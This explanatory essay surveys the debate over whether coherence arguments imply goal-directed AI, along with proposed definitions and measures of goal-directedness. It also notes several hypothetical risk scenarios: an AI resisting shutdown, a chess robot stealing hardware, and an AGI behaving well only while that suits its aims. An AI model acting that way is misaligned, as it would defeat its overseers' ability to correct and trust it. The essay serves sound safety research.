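Grace's starting hypothesis was that the agent will end up much as it was before, but less conflicted. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying or selling a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. A trader could buy its red ball for 10 blue balls and sell it back for 15, leaving the creature five blue balls poorer. Grace thought the creature was more likely to settle on a fixed price, such as 12, than to start wanting something new, like a particular sequence of red and blue balls, red squares, or a ride on a dolphin. With a fixed price of 12, it would refuse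 both of the trader's offers.

She also expected coherent strategies to waste less, and waste makes it harder to achieve anything. If two people who want to go to different places take turns driving, they will get less far in any direction than either would alone. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different priorities will expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, wasting much of their work even if none of them tries to sabotage the others.

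Grace combined these two hypotheses into a third, that individual agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. This is a stronger claim than that the average rises, since the average could rise even if many agents became less goal-directed. The prediction depends on agents' preferences staying close to their original ones. A creature that comes to value a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones is much like it was before, but wastes less. A creature that comes to want to ride a dolphin might be coherent and yet achieve very little in a world full of balls and without dolphins.

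Her last hypothesis was that making an agent's preferences more coherent rarely produces something like Shah's twitching robot or an agent indifferent to everything. She thought AI systems with something like preferences would probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and end up pursuing them more shrewdly. She granted that someone could still build a twitching robot on purpose.

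These hypotheses rest mainly on the assumption that agents change as little as they need to. Grace gave examples of this rather than a proof, and conceded in a note that there may be no well-defined right way to correct one's own incoherent preferences. The assumption is plausible for the balls, where a small change removes the loss. It is harder to apply if the preferences are feelings combined with prohibitions, because it isn't clear which change counts as small.

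A commenter also objected to her scale from less to more goal-directed. The commenter pointed out that other organisms are all strongly directed towards reproduction in their different ways, so it isn't obvious that human intelligence came with stronger direction. Obsession and addiction are highly directed, but they haven't come to dominate among intelligent animals. People mostly pursue several goals at once and accept less than the maximum of each. On this view, pressure towards coherence could exist without leading to the single-minded pursuit of one outcome that makes a machine dangerous.

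### How strong the push is

Grace did not claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She wrote that nobody knows how strong the incentive is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have evidently not been enough to make humans coherent, since people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She thought the human case was weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly done things that took humans a very long time, and because how hard it is to become more coherent depends on the machinery available. Other pressures may also have worked against coherence in humans, for instance if hypocrisy benefits social animals.

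Two weeks after the post, AI Impacts published a summary page, with Grace as its main author, that listed the conditions an agent must meet before the incentive changes it:

- It can detect its incoherence, which may be hard if this is a logical relationship among many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss moves it to become coherent, instead of leading it to conclude that losing money must be good because each trade was good.
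- It is in a position to change its own preferences.

Assistant-Bot could fail to meet any one of these conditions. It may keep no record of the original $5 offer. A dollar a week may not justify overhauling its decision-making. It may reason that it approved each step, so the result must be fine. And its developers may not let it rewrite itself, in which case any change depends on them.

AI Impacts described a pressure that exists but acts, "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant". It applies only to things with preferences that their own choices can frustrate, as Grace had said in her post. She added that something similar might still act on systems without preferences, since their makers could correct unwanted behaviour and competition could favour systems that used resources consistently.

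### What Shah and Grace agreed on

Shah began his reply by saying that Grace had misunderstood the view he was arguing against. Her argument starts with "Whatever things you care about". He thought it "goes through fine" if the agent cares about things and those things are likely to be simple, unlike the utility function made to order for the twitching robot. But in that case the argument assumes goal-directedness from the start. He had meant to deny that one can begin with a superintelligent agent and deduce from principles of rationality that it must care about something.

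Shah admitted that the point sounds almost obvious when put like that, but said he used to hear people make this deduction fairly often. He thought Yudkowsky's Stanford lecture gave the impression that the deduction works, although a careful listener would notice that the AI in the lecture is programmed with "objects of concern".

On balance, Shah agreed that a superintelligent AI would care about things, but he thought it depended on how people built the AI. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions in a field using stored knowledge and rules) would not care about anything, and it had not been obvious in advance that such systems could never lead to general intelligence. He also thought it questionable, at best, whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, cared about anything. A later commenter suggested that GPT-3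 does care, in a broad sense, about following its current prompt.

Grace asked whether the disagreement would disappear if they separated two claims. Something weakly has goals if it has "some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes". It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximize expected utility. She then restated the argument:

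1. We will have superintelligent machines.
2. They will weakly have goals, for various reasons.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform until it strongly has goals.
4. Therefore we will have superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

She asked whether Shah disputed only step 2 and accepted that the argument works wherever step 2 holds. He answered, "Yes, that's basically right". He also found the move from weakly to strongly having goals interesting, but he wanted to highlight that "intelligent, therefore weakly has goals" was a relatively weak step in the existing arguments, and that mathematics and logic alone don't establish it.

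Grace pictured a gradient of goal-directedness with a pull towards the upper end. She thought the pull probably doesn't exist at zero. It might become substantial as soon as an agent has the slightest goal, or stay weak until the agent is already close to maximizing. Shah said he didn't know how strong the effect was either. When Grace posted the AI Impacts summary for correction, he wrote that it looked good to him.

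Grace also explained why she had misread Shah. She had always taken coherence arguments to concern only the step from weakly to strongly having goals, so when he said they didn't work, she assumed he meant that step. She had also thought he was considering agents in general. Some of those weakly have goals, and since coherence pressure acts on them, she expected agents on average to become at least somewhat more goal-directed.

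The agreement leaves much of the argument resting on step 2, which Grace's restatement supports only with "various reasons". One reason she mentioned was that the machines will do something, which might count as weakly having goals. But if it does, the random number generator wired to motors weakly has goals too, although it has no preferences that could conflict. A commenter on Shah's original post had suggested that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest, and wondered whether theorems could show how little goal-directedness is enough. Such theorems would help show where on Grace's gradient the pull begins.

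Later in the same thread, Shah said that some programs are certainly more coherent than others even when they don't search for the plan that scores highest, but that this had little to do with whether they would take over the world. A commenter proposed a counterexample, an AI that only answers questions and works to remove inconsistencies from its picture of the world. The commenter thought that if you gave this AI extra memory, it would probably use the memory to build a larger consistent picture. Shah doubted that a language model trained to reason step by step would make good use of an external memory unless someone also trained it to. He thought consistent beliefs need not produce an agent that looks for resources.

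### From "imply" to "entail"

Shah had asked how to prevent the misunderstanding, since he thought Grace's response was a common one. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, suggested changing the title because "imply" often means "make more likely" in ordinary speech, whereas Shah meant it in the mathematical sense. Bensinger's alternatives were "Coherence arguments require that the system care about something", "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" and "Coherence theorems do not entail goal-directed behavior on their own".

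The title of Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* keeps the old wording, but LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists Shah's post with "entail" instead of "imply". With the new title, Shah's post no longer appears to contradict Grace's. Coherence arguments can push towards goal-directed behaviour without entailing it, just as weighting a die can make a six more likely without guaranteeing it.

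In 2026 a critic said that people use "coherence arguments" for a family of arguments, including some about how developers train AI, and that arguments in this family often do entail goal-directed behaviour. A defender of the title replied that the usual coherence arguments concern an agent that satisfies its own preferences well, and that a forecast about training is a different kind of argument. Bensinger's third suggestion would also have answered this complaint, because the phrase "coherence theorems" excludes such forecasts.

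### Would an incoherent creature want to reform?

In a note to her post, Grace set aside a doubt about whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Later in 2021 she asked LessWrong readers whether incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than to become less so.

Grace used Yudkowsky's pizza version of the money pump, in which someone pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. This person liked every swap. The loss of a penny is equivalent to losing some pizza, which is bad, but also to a series of improvements in pizza, which is good. Grace asked why the person should reform because of the bad equivalence and ignore the good one.

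The problem gets worse as the inconsistency spreads. Suppose you are indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If you start with four apples, you are willing to sell two for $1 each and spend the $2 on one apple, which leaves you with three. Repeating these trades leaves you with two. You were indifferent at every step, so by your own standards four apples are worth the same as two. You could also sell an apple for $2, buy two for $1 each, and repeat this until you had as many apples as you liked. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to you, it is worth both one apple and two, so you value bread inconsistently too.

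Grace compared this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. A creature that can justify any valuation can equally justify making its preferences more coherent or less coherent. She noticed that, in practice, slightly incoherent people don't think they are indifferent between everything, and they seem to become more coherent over time. But she wanted an account of why that would also apply to "alien AI minds".

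In reply, one reader compared incoherence to the difference between sacred and secular values. A person can be incoherent about one and coherent about the other, provided they never trade between them or trade in only one direction. Another thought the claim was false in general, because a rock has no reason to become an agent, but true of evolved creatures, because those that oscillate endlessly waste energy and die out. On this view, the pressure comes from selection and doesn't depend on the creature's own standards. A third observed that real brains are noisy, so choices between nearly equal options will be somewhat random, and that randomness is sometimes the best policy, as in rock paper scissors.

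The fullest answer began with designers. People care about future states of the world, so they will try not to build an AI that considers all of them equally good. It then turned to how a mind might keep itself in order, using the human brain as the model. Nobody can think about a whole future at once, so we attend to some features of a situation and overlook others, and this easily produces circular preferences. Suppose you win a prize and may choose among three sets of plates:

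- A: five lovely plates;
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones;
- C: five plates of acceptable quality.

You might choose B over A because it contains more plates, but choose C over B, and A over C, because the average quality is higher. A trader who charged 25 cents a swap could take you from A to B to C and back to A for 75 cents. But Grace predicted that you would soon notice you had the same plates as three swaps earlier and less money. People who notice that they are working against themselves and stop are better off in every respect, so the habit of noticing gets reinforced.

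This explanation of why the plate owner reforms assumes that one preference is outside the cycle, since the owner always prefers more money to less, other things being equal. In Grace's apple example, the preferences about money are inconsistent too, so the owner has no settled preference by which to recognize a loss. The explanation also assumes that the owner compares the present with the past. A machine that compared each offer only with what it held at that moment would keep paying the 25 cents.

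## Health points: attempts to define the goal-directedness that risk arguments need

Grace's argument needs preferences that exist apart from the choices they lead to, but when she tried to describe such preferences she fell back on behaviour. Richard Ngo made a more general point in a comment on her post. He thought better evidence that advanced AI will maximize expected utility wouldn't help as long as nobody could explain what it means for a real agent to do so. He said he didn't know what it meant to claim that anything with weak goals has reason to become a maximizer, and he didn't think anyone else did either.

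Ngo explained this with an analogy that he admitted was exaggerated. Characters in many games have health points, which fall when they take damage, and they die when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in some class of games, for example that having more is always good, but this would tell us little about people. Someone might insist that people have something like health points, since too much damage kills them, and might define the points by an internal feature, "the tendency to die in a range of circumstances". Ngo modelled this phrase on Grace's tentative definition of a preference. He thought expected utility was like health points: interesting to reason about in some formal settings and clearly related to something important, but in a way nobody yet understood well. He thought using it in place of goal-directedness would "obscure our conceptual confusion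 under a misleading layer of formalism".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, loved the analogy but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He imagined a theorem showing that a rational doctor deciding whom to treat first must act as if every patient had a number of health points, reaching zero almost always meant death, and similar injuries took away similar numbers of points, such as five for a bullet in anyone's thigh. The doctor could then see that a patient with 4 points who is losing one an hour needs help before a patient with 12 who is losing two. The theorem would rely on an intuitive idea of damage that it didn't explain, but Kokotajlo thought it would still be a massive step forward.

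Ngo agreed that a system of health points (HP) would be useful for setting priorities, much as economists find utilities useful, but he expected trouble if doctors also used it to design treatments. A team trying to build an artificial liver "with the most HP possible" would be worse at understanding what a healthy liver is like at the level of cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, because health points aren't well defined at that level. He thought people make the same mistake when they reason about how to design advanced AI in terms of utilities. In his view, understanding goals requires talking about concepts, instincts and desires, and the part each plays in thinking.

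The two positions are compatible, since Kokotajlo's doctor compares patients while Ngo's builds an organ. Arguments about AI risk involve both kinds of task. We can perhaps predict that a machine with a known goal will avoid shutdown by treating it as a maximizer and ignoring its workings. But we need to know something about those workings to predict whether a given way of building machines will produce one with goals at all.

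Adam Shimi, who had been trying to define goal-directedness for about a year, thought utility functions could still help. He said the mistake was to treat them all as equally meaningful. A utility function that encodes only one exact course of events doesn't look like a goal, and he expected that thinking about cognition would help find restrictions that leave only the functions that do. Ngo doubted this, because researchers in the era of symbolic AI, who wrote knowledge into programs as explicit rules, had tried to map internal concepts onto mathematical formalisms and had failed badly. He encouraged Shimi to explain what would be different this time. Shimi replied that the mapping might be easier when the aim is to understand behaviour rather than to build a capable system.

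### Winning at a game with new rules

Shah had encountered the problem in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the post before his one on coherence, where he compared two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the board and the rules to search through possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two play identically on an ordinary board.

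If the rules of tic-tac-toe are reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the player that searches for its moves still plays perfectly, but the player that takes its moves from a fixed table now loses to almost anyone. Only the searching player looks as if it was trying to win. Shah therefore suggested that an agent is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. The prediction that an AI will stop people from switching it off is of this kind, because it concerns a situation the AI has not met before.

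Searching for the best action is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Many humans are goal-directed without having any goal written into their brains, and the agent that picks actions beginning with "A" could find one by searching through all its actions, yet not be goal-directed. Shah also needed to exclude goals such as "follow this exact policy", since otherwise the table would have a goal too. He wanted to count "human well-being" but not "pick actions that start with the letter A", and said he didn't know how to distinguish the two kinds of goal in theory.

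Shah noticed that an agent might pass the test for either of two reasons. It might really pursue a goal, so that predictions based on the goal are accurate, or we might know too little to make better predictions. For example, an observer who knows nothing about OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, can only predict that it will try to win. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can infer that it has never met opponents who stand still to turn invisible and will probably cope badly with them. Shah thought that if we expect a superintelligent machine to seize resources only because we assume by default that anything clever pursues a goal, we should be much less certain about what it will do in extreme situations.

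One reader observed that making the table must have taken goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that something has to select the wanted behaviour from all possible behaviours, but said that it need not be inside the system or long-term. Another reader asked why an AI that does whatever a particular person likes doesn't have a goal. Shah had originally not wanted to count such systems as goal-directed. If his assistant pursued X while he did and switched to Y when he did, it seemed to him that X had never really been the assistant's goal. He later stopped excluding these systems but still thought the difference was important.

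### Six traits, or behaviour alone

In a 2020 series of posts setting out the case for AI risk from first principles, Ngo argued that behaviour is a poor guide to the goals of a system that reasons imperfectly. Such a system can be trying to do something without taking the best actions for it, so one has to examine how it thinks. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had defined an optimizer in this way, as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Ngo thought this promising but wondered what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The definition also put people in the same class as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters step by step.

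He proposed six traits, each a matter of degree:

- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. A model trained on abstract physics data might know a great deal about the world without including itself.
- *Planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans often follow moral rules instead.
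- *Scale*: distant and long-term effects influence its choice.
- *Coherence*: all its parts work towards the plan it judges best. In this sense a person with conflicting impulses lacks coherence, whether or not anyone could money-pump them.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo thought a calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it sends drivers round traffic jams. He also proposed thinking of an agent's goals in terms of its own concepts, which might refer to its thoughts, to rules or to events in the world. A goal then extends to new situations as those concepts do. This avoids utility functions that nobody would recognize as goals, but the definition is hard to apply until someone can identify a system's concepts.

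In June 2020 Shimi argued the opposite, that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. He reasoned that researchers want to know whether a system is goal-directed in order to predict whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend only on what it does. If two systems that behave identically could differ in goal-directedness, knowing the difference wouldn't improve the prediction. He compared this to anger. If you would act the same whether you were angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter to someone wondering whether you will punch them.

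Shimi used "behaviour" to mean what a system would do in all possible situations, which nobody could record in full. His view is therefore less extreme than it sounds. The two tic-tac-toe players differ by his standard, because they would act differently under the reversed rules. He also accepted that examining a system's internal structure is the only practical way to learn how it would behave in most situations, but he did not make that structure part of the definition of goal-directedness.

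A critic pointed out a gap in the argument: even if an effect depends only on an object's size and not its colour, the things we use to predict it need not depend on size alone. Goal-directedness could be a cause of behaviour, in which case it might well be a fact about a system's insides. Shimi accepted the objection and said he had no conclusive argument, but still thought the behavioural approach worth trying. Ngo suggested that people could describe a single pattern at two levels, as thinking or as behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which came out of research at MIRI, similarly presents both a behavioural account and one based on how an agent represents and uses its goal.

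### Five tests for a definition

Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected intuitions about goal-directedness in their literature review and turned them into five tests for any definition. They presented the tests as a way to force a discussion and didn't claim that every goal-directed system must pass them.

The review's test about goals responds directly to Shah. It requires the space of goals to be smaller than the set of all utility functions, or to consist of something else, such as Ngo's concepts. Another test is that the more goal-directed a system is, the more it should help to explain the system by its goals instead of its mechanism. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it works as designed, or treat it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. Dennett called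 the third way the intentional stance and was willing to take it even towards thermostats.

Generalization, which Shah had emphasized, also has a long history in psychology. For more than fifty years, researchers have contrasted goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible but takes more effort, with habits, which are quick and rigid and fail when conditions change. In these terms, the tic-tac-toe table is pure habit. The requirement that a goal-directed system consider long-term consequences appeared almost only in writing about AI. The review connected this requirement to dangers such as convergent instrumental subgoals, which matter only to a system that looks beyond the immediate results of its actions.

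The last test is about competence, which the review divided into the ability to achieve a goal and efficiency, meaning how quickly a system moves towards its goal. Ability matters only up to the minimum needed to reveal the goal, because a weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. Efficiency should rise with goal-directedness, though Jessica Taylor's quantilizer may be an exception. This design for a safer AI picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one, so it gives up some efficiency in the hope of still achieving the goal.

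The review tested existing proposals and found that the intentional stance did fairly well but was too vague. People have treated very simple programs as if they had minds, including ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' own sentences into questions. Two proposals seemed most promising. One, suggested by Fernandez, was to make the intentional stance precise by asking whether utility maximization gives the most efficient description of a system. The other was a formula by Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher.

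### Charging for the goal

Both proposals deal with Shah's utility function, which is constructed to fit the behaviour, by penalizing its length. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg had already tested something like Fernandez's idea in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They observed paths through small artificial environments and calculated the probability that each came from a device or an agent. A device is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. An agent has a goal and learns about its surroundings. They inferred possible goals using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

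The comparison gives simpler explanations more weight. For example, suppose a rule for running in circles takes 10 bits to write down, while the simplest agent that would do the same takes 30. If both predict the path perfectly, the device is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable. But if something heads straight for one zone from many starting points and around many obstacles, a device needs extra instructions for each case, unlike an agent. The results matched these intuitions, with running in circles classed as device-like, going straight to a particular zone as agent-like, and other paths in between.

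Kosoy's measure, which she calls goal-directed intelligence, depends on how hard it is to do as well as the agent. Take the agent's policy, a utility function U and some prior beliefs about the environment. Among all policies that would achieve at least as much expected utility, find the one with the shortest description. The score for that choice of U and beliefs is

g = K(shortest policy that does at least as well) − K(U) − D

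Here K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and D is a penalty for beliefs that differ from a standard prior favouring simple environments. The policy's score is the highest g that any choice of U and beliefs gives it. An agent therefore scores well if some goal is short to state and the agent's performance on it is hard to match.

The formula excludes the twitching robot because every policy does at least as well as itself. The shortest equally good policy can't be longer than the robot's own, whatever U we try. With D left at zero and invented lengths, three cases look like this:

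| Policy | Shortest equally good policy | Length of U | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch constantly | 20 bits | 25 bits | −5 |
| Follow a stored list of 1,000 random choices | 1,000 bits | 1,005 bits | −5 |
| Do well at a difficult task | 5,000 bits | 300 bits | 4,700 |

For the stored list, Shah's function takes about as long to describe as the policy because it contains the policy. One can recover the list by looking up which action gets a 1 after each history. The constant twitcher has a short utility function, but describing it by that function saves little because its policy is also short.

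In a later version, Kosoy replaced the shortest equally good policy with the probability that a policy drawn at random would do at least as well. The score is roughly −log₂ of that probability, minus the length of U. The result depends on how the policies are drawn. If a coin flip decides each of 1,000 choices between twitching and keeping still, the chance of twitching every time is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the constant twitcher scores 1,000 − 25 = 975. If policies are instead drawn with probability proportional to their simplicity, the chance is about 2⁻²⁰ and the score returns to −5. Subtracting the length of U is enough to exclude the random list, but excluding the constant twitcher also requires drawing policies in a way that favors simple ones.

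The original formula has a similar problem with chess. A short program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly, given enough time, so no chess player could score much more than the length of that program. Kosoy also has a version for machines with limited computing power. Its measure of complexity takes computation into account, so exhaustive search no longer counts as a simple way to play perfectly.

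Her formula passes the review's efficiency test. Suppose two policies pursue the same goal with the same beliefs, the formula subtracts 100 bits in total for that goal and those beliefs, and the policies score 50 and 30. Some policy shorter than 150 bits must do at least as well as the one scoring 30, because otherwise that one would have scored 50 too. No policy that short does as well as the one scoring 50, so the higher-scoring policy achieves more expected utility. The formula doesn't account for how far ahead the agent looks. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can apply the formula directly to a real system.

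### Better than a guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which a computer can calculate, at least for small problems. It is roughly how much better we predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses completely at random. The prediction uses the most random policy that achieves a certain level of utility, at whichever level best fits the agent's choices.

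Consider a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, while guessing at random gives it 0.5. The average improvement is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1, and one that chooses by coin toss scores 0. A mouse that always goes the wrong way also scores 1, since its choices depend just as much on where the cheese is. If the utility is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal, but assuming the mouse pursues that utility doesn't help predict its choices, so the score is 0. This addresses Ngo's concern about an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

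*Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a guard against utility functions that fit only one policy's behaviour. One can require the goal to concern variables other than the system's own actions, such as the state of its environment. The twitching robot gets a perfect score for pursuing twitches without this requirement, but if the goal must be about the room, a robot whose twitches leave the room unchanged scores zero. The mathematics doesn't determine which variables to use, and the participants disagreed about the same choice in the case of the trader who goes in circles.

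The experiments tested the measure on various policies in small Markov decision processes, using algorithms that work for one known utility function or search a whole class of them. They show that the measure can be calculated, unlike Kosoy's, but not yet what it would reveal about a large model. The researchers hoped to use a neural network's internal activity as input for candidate utility functions, so that the result would reflect more than behaviour. *Towards measuring goal-directedness in AI systems* (Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, 2024) instead asks whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that reward only a few states.

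### A thermostat, a robot, a chess program and an assistant

The definitions disagree most about simple machines. The table below applies each definition to four systems, though few of the verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions. Shimi's thesis and the review's five tests have no row because they apply to definitions rather than to systems.

| Definition | Thermostat | Twitching robot | Chess program that searches | Language-model assistant |
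|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal predicts what it does in new situations | Barely | No | Yes, within the game | Partly, but the goal changes with the instructions |
| Six traits | Almost none | None | Planning, consequentialism and flexibility, on the board only | Some planning and flexibility, with scale and coherence in doubt |
| Intentional stance | Yes, for Dennett | No | Yes | Often useful, but easily overdone |
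| Agent or device | Device | Device | Probably agent | Likely to vary with the task |
| Kosoy's formula | Near zero | Zero or less | High, if computation counts | Too hard to calculate |
| Maximum entropy measure | High for room temperature | High for twitches, none for the room | High for winning | Depends on the goal one tests |

Definitions of goal-directedness give different verdicts on a thermostat. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior very well, which is enough to make it goal-directed under the maximum entropy measure. *Agents and Devices* classifies it as a device, because "It turns on the heating below 20 degrees" predicts its behavior equally well and is simpler. Shah's test also counts against the thermostat, because although it can handle a cold night, it will keep heating an overheated room if someone swaps the wires for heating and cooling.

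All the definitions can exclude the twitching robot, although the maximum entropy measure does so only if we rule out goals about the robot's own movements. *Defining Agency*, a paper in the philosophy of biology by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, discusses a human version of the case. It requires that an agent's actions can succeed or fail by some norm, so it does not count involuntary tremors, which can't fail, as the acts of an agent.

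An ordinary chess program has a goal by most of these standards but threatens no one. It considers only moves on the board, so it meets Ngo's criteria of planning and consequentialism but not self-awareness or scale. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would steal hardware to play better. A language-model assistant is harder to place because its goals, if it has any, mostly come from its instructions. It resembles Shah's imaginary assistant, which pursues a goal X only while Shah does.

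### Tests on language models

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal given in its instructions. They chose tasks that require gathering information, making a cognitive effort and carrying out a plan, and tested the relevant abilities separately on subtasks. They used the subtask results to estimate how well the model could do on the whole task, then compared that with how well it actually did. A model that measures accurately when asked only to measure, but takes too few measurements in a longer task, scores lower than one that uses the same skill fully.

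The models tested were early-2025 systems from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most were not fully goal-directed by this standard. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, differed from its raw performance, and changed only moderately when the prompt urged it to try harder. The consistency suggests that the test measures more than skill at one task. But a high score would show that a model works hard at the goals people give it, not that it has a goal it would pursue against their wishes.

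Others doubt that there is a fact to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies problems with both the behavioural approach and the attempt to find goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The two bets on the mouse show how much a measurer has to decide in advance, since the same behaviour may fit a utility function about cheese or one about turning left. Even so, a measure that depends on a choice of goals can be informative once someone has chosen them, as the mouse's score is.

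In 2026, *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* was more optimistic. It proposed tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it merely appears to have goals or contains a mechanism that stores and stabilizes them. For example, if you turn a thermostat's dial and the room settles at the new temperature, you have found where the thermostat stores its target. According to the abstract, the framework covers systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to organisms and language models, so having such a mechanism can't by itself be what makes an AI dangerous.

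Some researchers have avoided the question by using a weaker notion. In December 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a model of AI motivations that defines a motivation as a pattern that pushes an AI toward actions expected to lead to some result. One example is a pattern that favors adding a closing bracket after every opening bracket in computer code. An AI can have motivations in this sense without having a coherent long-term goal. The model is only a way of predicting what an AI will do, and doesn't claim that motivations exist as separate mechanisms inside it. On Grace's scale, an AI with such motivations weakly has goals.

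### What an argument for danger requires

A commenter on the literature review thought the reviewers should start by looking for a definition of goal-directedness that makes the standard arguments for AI risk work, rather than by collecting what people mean by the term. If they found that no such definition exists, they should conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shah agreed that the choice between definitions should depend on whether they make the arguments work. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to show directly that no definition works. He was betting that if the arguments failed for the cluster of ideas people actually have in mind, that would be strong evidence that they fail in general, though he expected the arguments to hold.

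By this standard, the fact that a system is easy to explain by a goal doesn't support much. Shah responded to the review that such a definition might capture what people mean by a goal without telling us much about AI risk, which his earlier example of his relatives' laptops had already illustrated. The reviewers replied that human intuitions about such systems are better calibrated, so we should put more trust in scenarios that involve them. This gives us a reason to trust an existing prediction of danger, but no reason to predict danger in the first place.

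Kosoy's formula and the maximum entropy measure have a related limitation. A high score on the first means that an agent is hard to match at something, and a high score on the second means that its choices depend on some outcome. Whether the agent will gather resources or avoid shutdown depends on what the outcome is, how far ahead the agent looks and which actions it considers. Either measure could supply one premise in an argument for danger, but the others would have to come from elsewhere. One could calculate the maximum entropy score for a long-term goal in an environment where people can switch the agent off, but a high score would then reflect behaviour already observed there.

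Shah's test fits the argument better, because resisting shutdown is behaviour in a new situation. But the test supports a prediction of resistance only if "it pursues this goal" remains accurate in that situation, and a system can generalize well within a game while its off switch has no effect on its behaviour. Ngo's traits fit best, because a system that understands its place in the world, makes long plans, judges them by large-scale outcomes and adapts them has nearly everything it needs to notice that staying on would help. Ngo added that the content of the goal also matters, since a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

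The more closely a definition of goal-directedness supports the risk argument, the harder it is to assume that advanced AI will satisfy it. Chess programs show that people can build machines whose behaviour can be predicted from a goal. The claim that an intelligent machine must have all six of Ngo's traits is much stronger, and the coherence theorems don't establish it. AI could also be dangerous without having goals. The critic who found the gap in Shimi's reasoning compared AI to nuclear weapons, which have no goals but can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them.

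In response to the review, Ngo argued for a definition that lets us predict goal-directedness from how developers train a system. He thought a definition that predicts a system's future behaviour from its past behaviour was of limited use, because no artificial general intelligence existed yet to observe. Once one did, it might behave well only while that suited its aims. And if people found that they had built a dangerous one, they would need to know how its goals had arisen so that they could change the training. Shimi thought researchers could address this only after they had a definition concrete enough to check in a finished system.

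## The route planner and the trained agent: where goals might come from instead

Ngo wanted to predict goal-directedness from the way developers train a system, which means asking what people will build and why. Shah had addressed that question in January 2019, in the post after his one on coherence. He thought people would build goal-directed AI by default, because we can easily phrase what we want from a machine as a goal and because reinforcement learning is designed to produce agents that pursue reward.

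If machines have goals because goals are useful, and not because rationality requires them, researchers can look for other designs that are just as useful, or try to persuade their colleagues that the usual design is too dangerous.

### Why people might want machines with goals

People have goals and want help achieving them. Shah noted that this is a reason to expect a person and a machine together to pursue goals, and that the machine may not need a goal of its own. The person could decide each morning what the machine should do, and the machine could plan only for that day. Only the person would then have a long-term goal, though Shah didn't think this would be safe, since a very powerful planner could probably do a lot of harm in a day. He conceded that once a machine is much more intelligent than its user, the user does best to hand over nearly every decision, and the machine then looks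 goal-directed.

Goals also help machines do better than people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly through move 37 of the second game, which professionals had not expected. A program that only copied human players would probably not have found that move. Shah thought goal-directed behaviour was one of the few known ways to exceed human performance, but he wanted to look for others. One idea was to learn how people reason and then run that reasoning for much longer than any person could.

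Shah was less impressed by the argument from reinforcement learning, at least as it stood in 2019. In theory, such an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward for the rest of time, which sounds like pursuing a long-term goal. But the agents of the time mostly repeated what had worked before and coped badly with anything new. They were also trained in episodes, so Shah expected them to care about the current episode at most. Training an AI chief executive in the standard way would mean letting it repeatedly run companies from start to finish and learn from the results. He concluded that developers would need some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system. About a year later, he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to general intelligence, and therefore that powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed.

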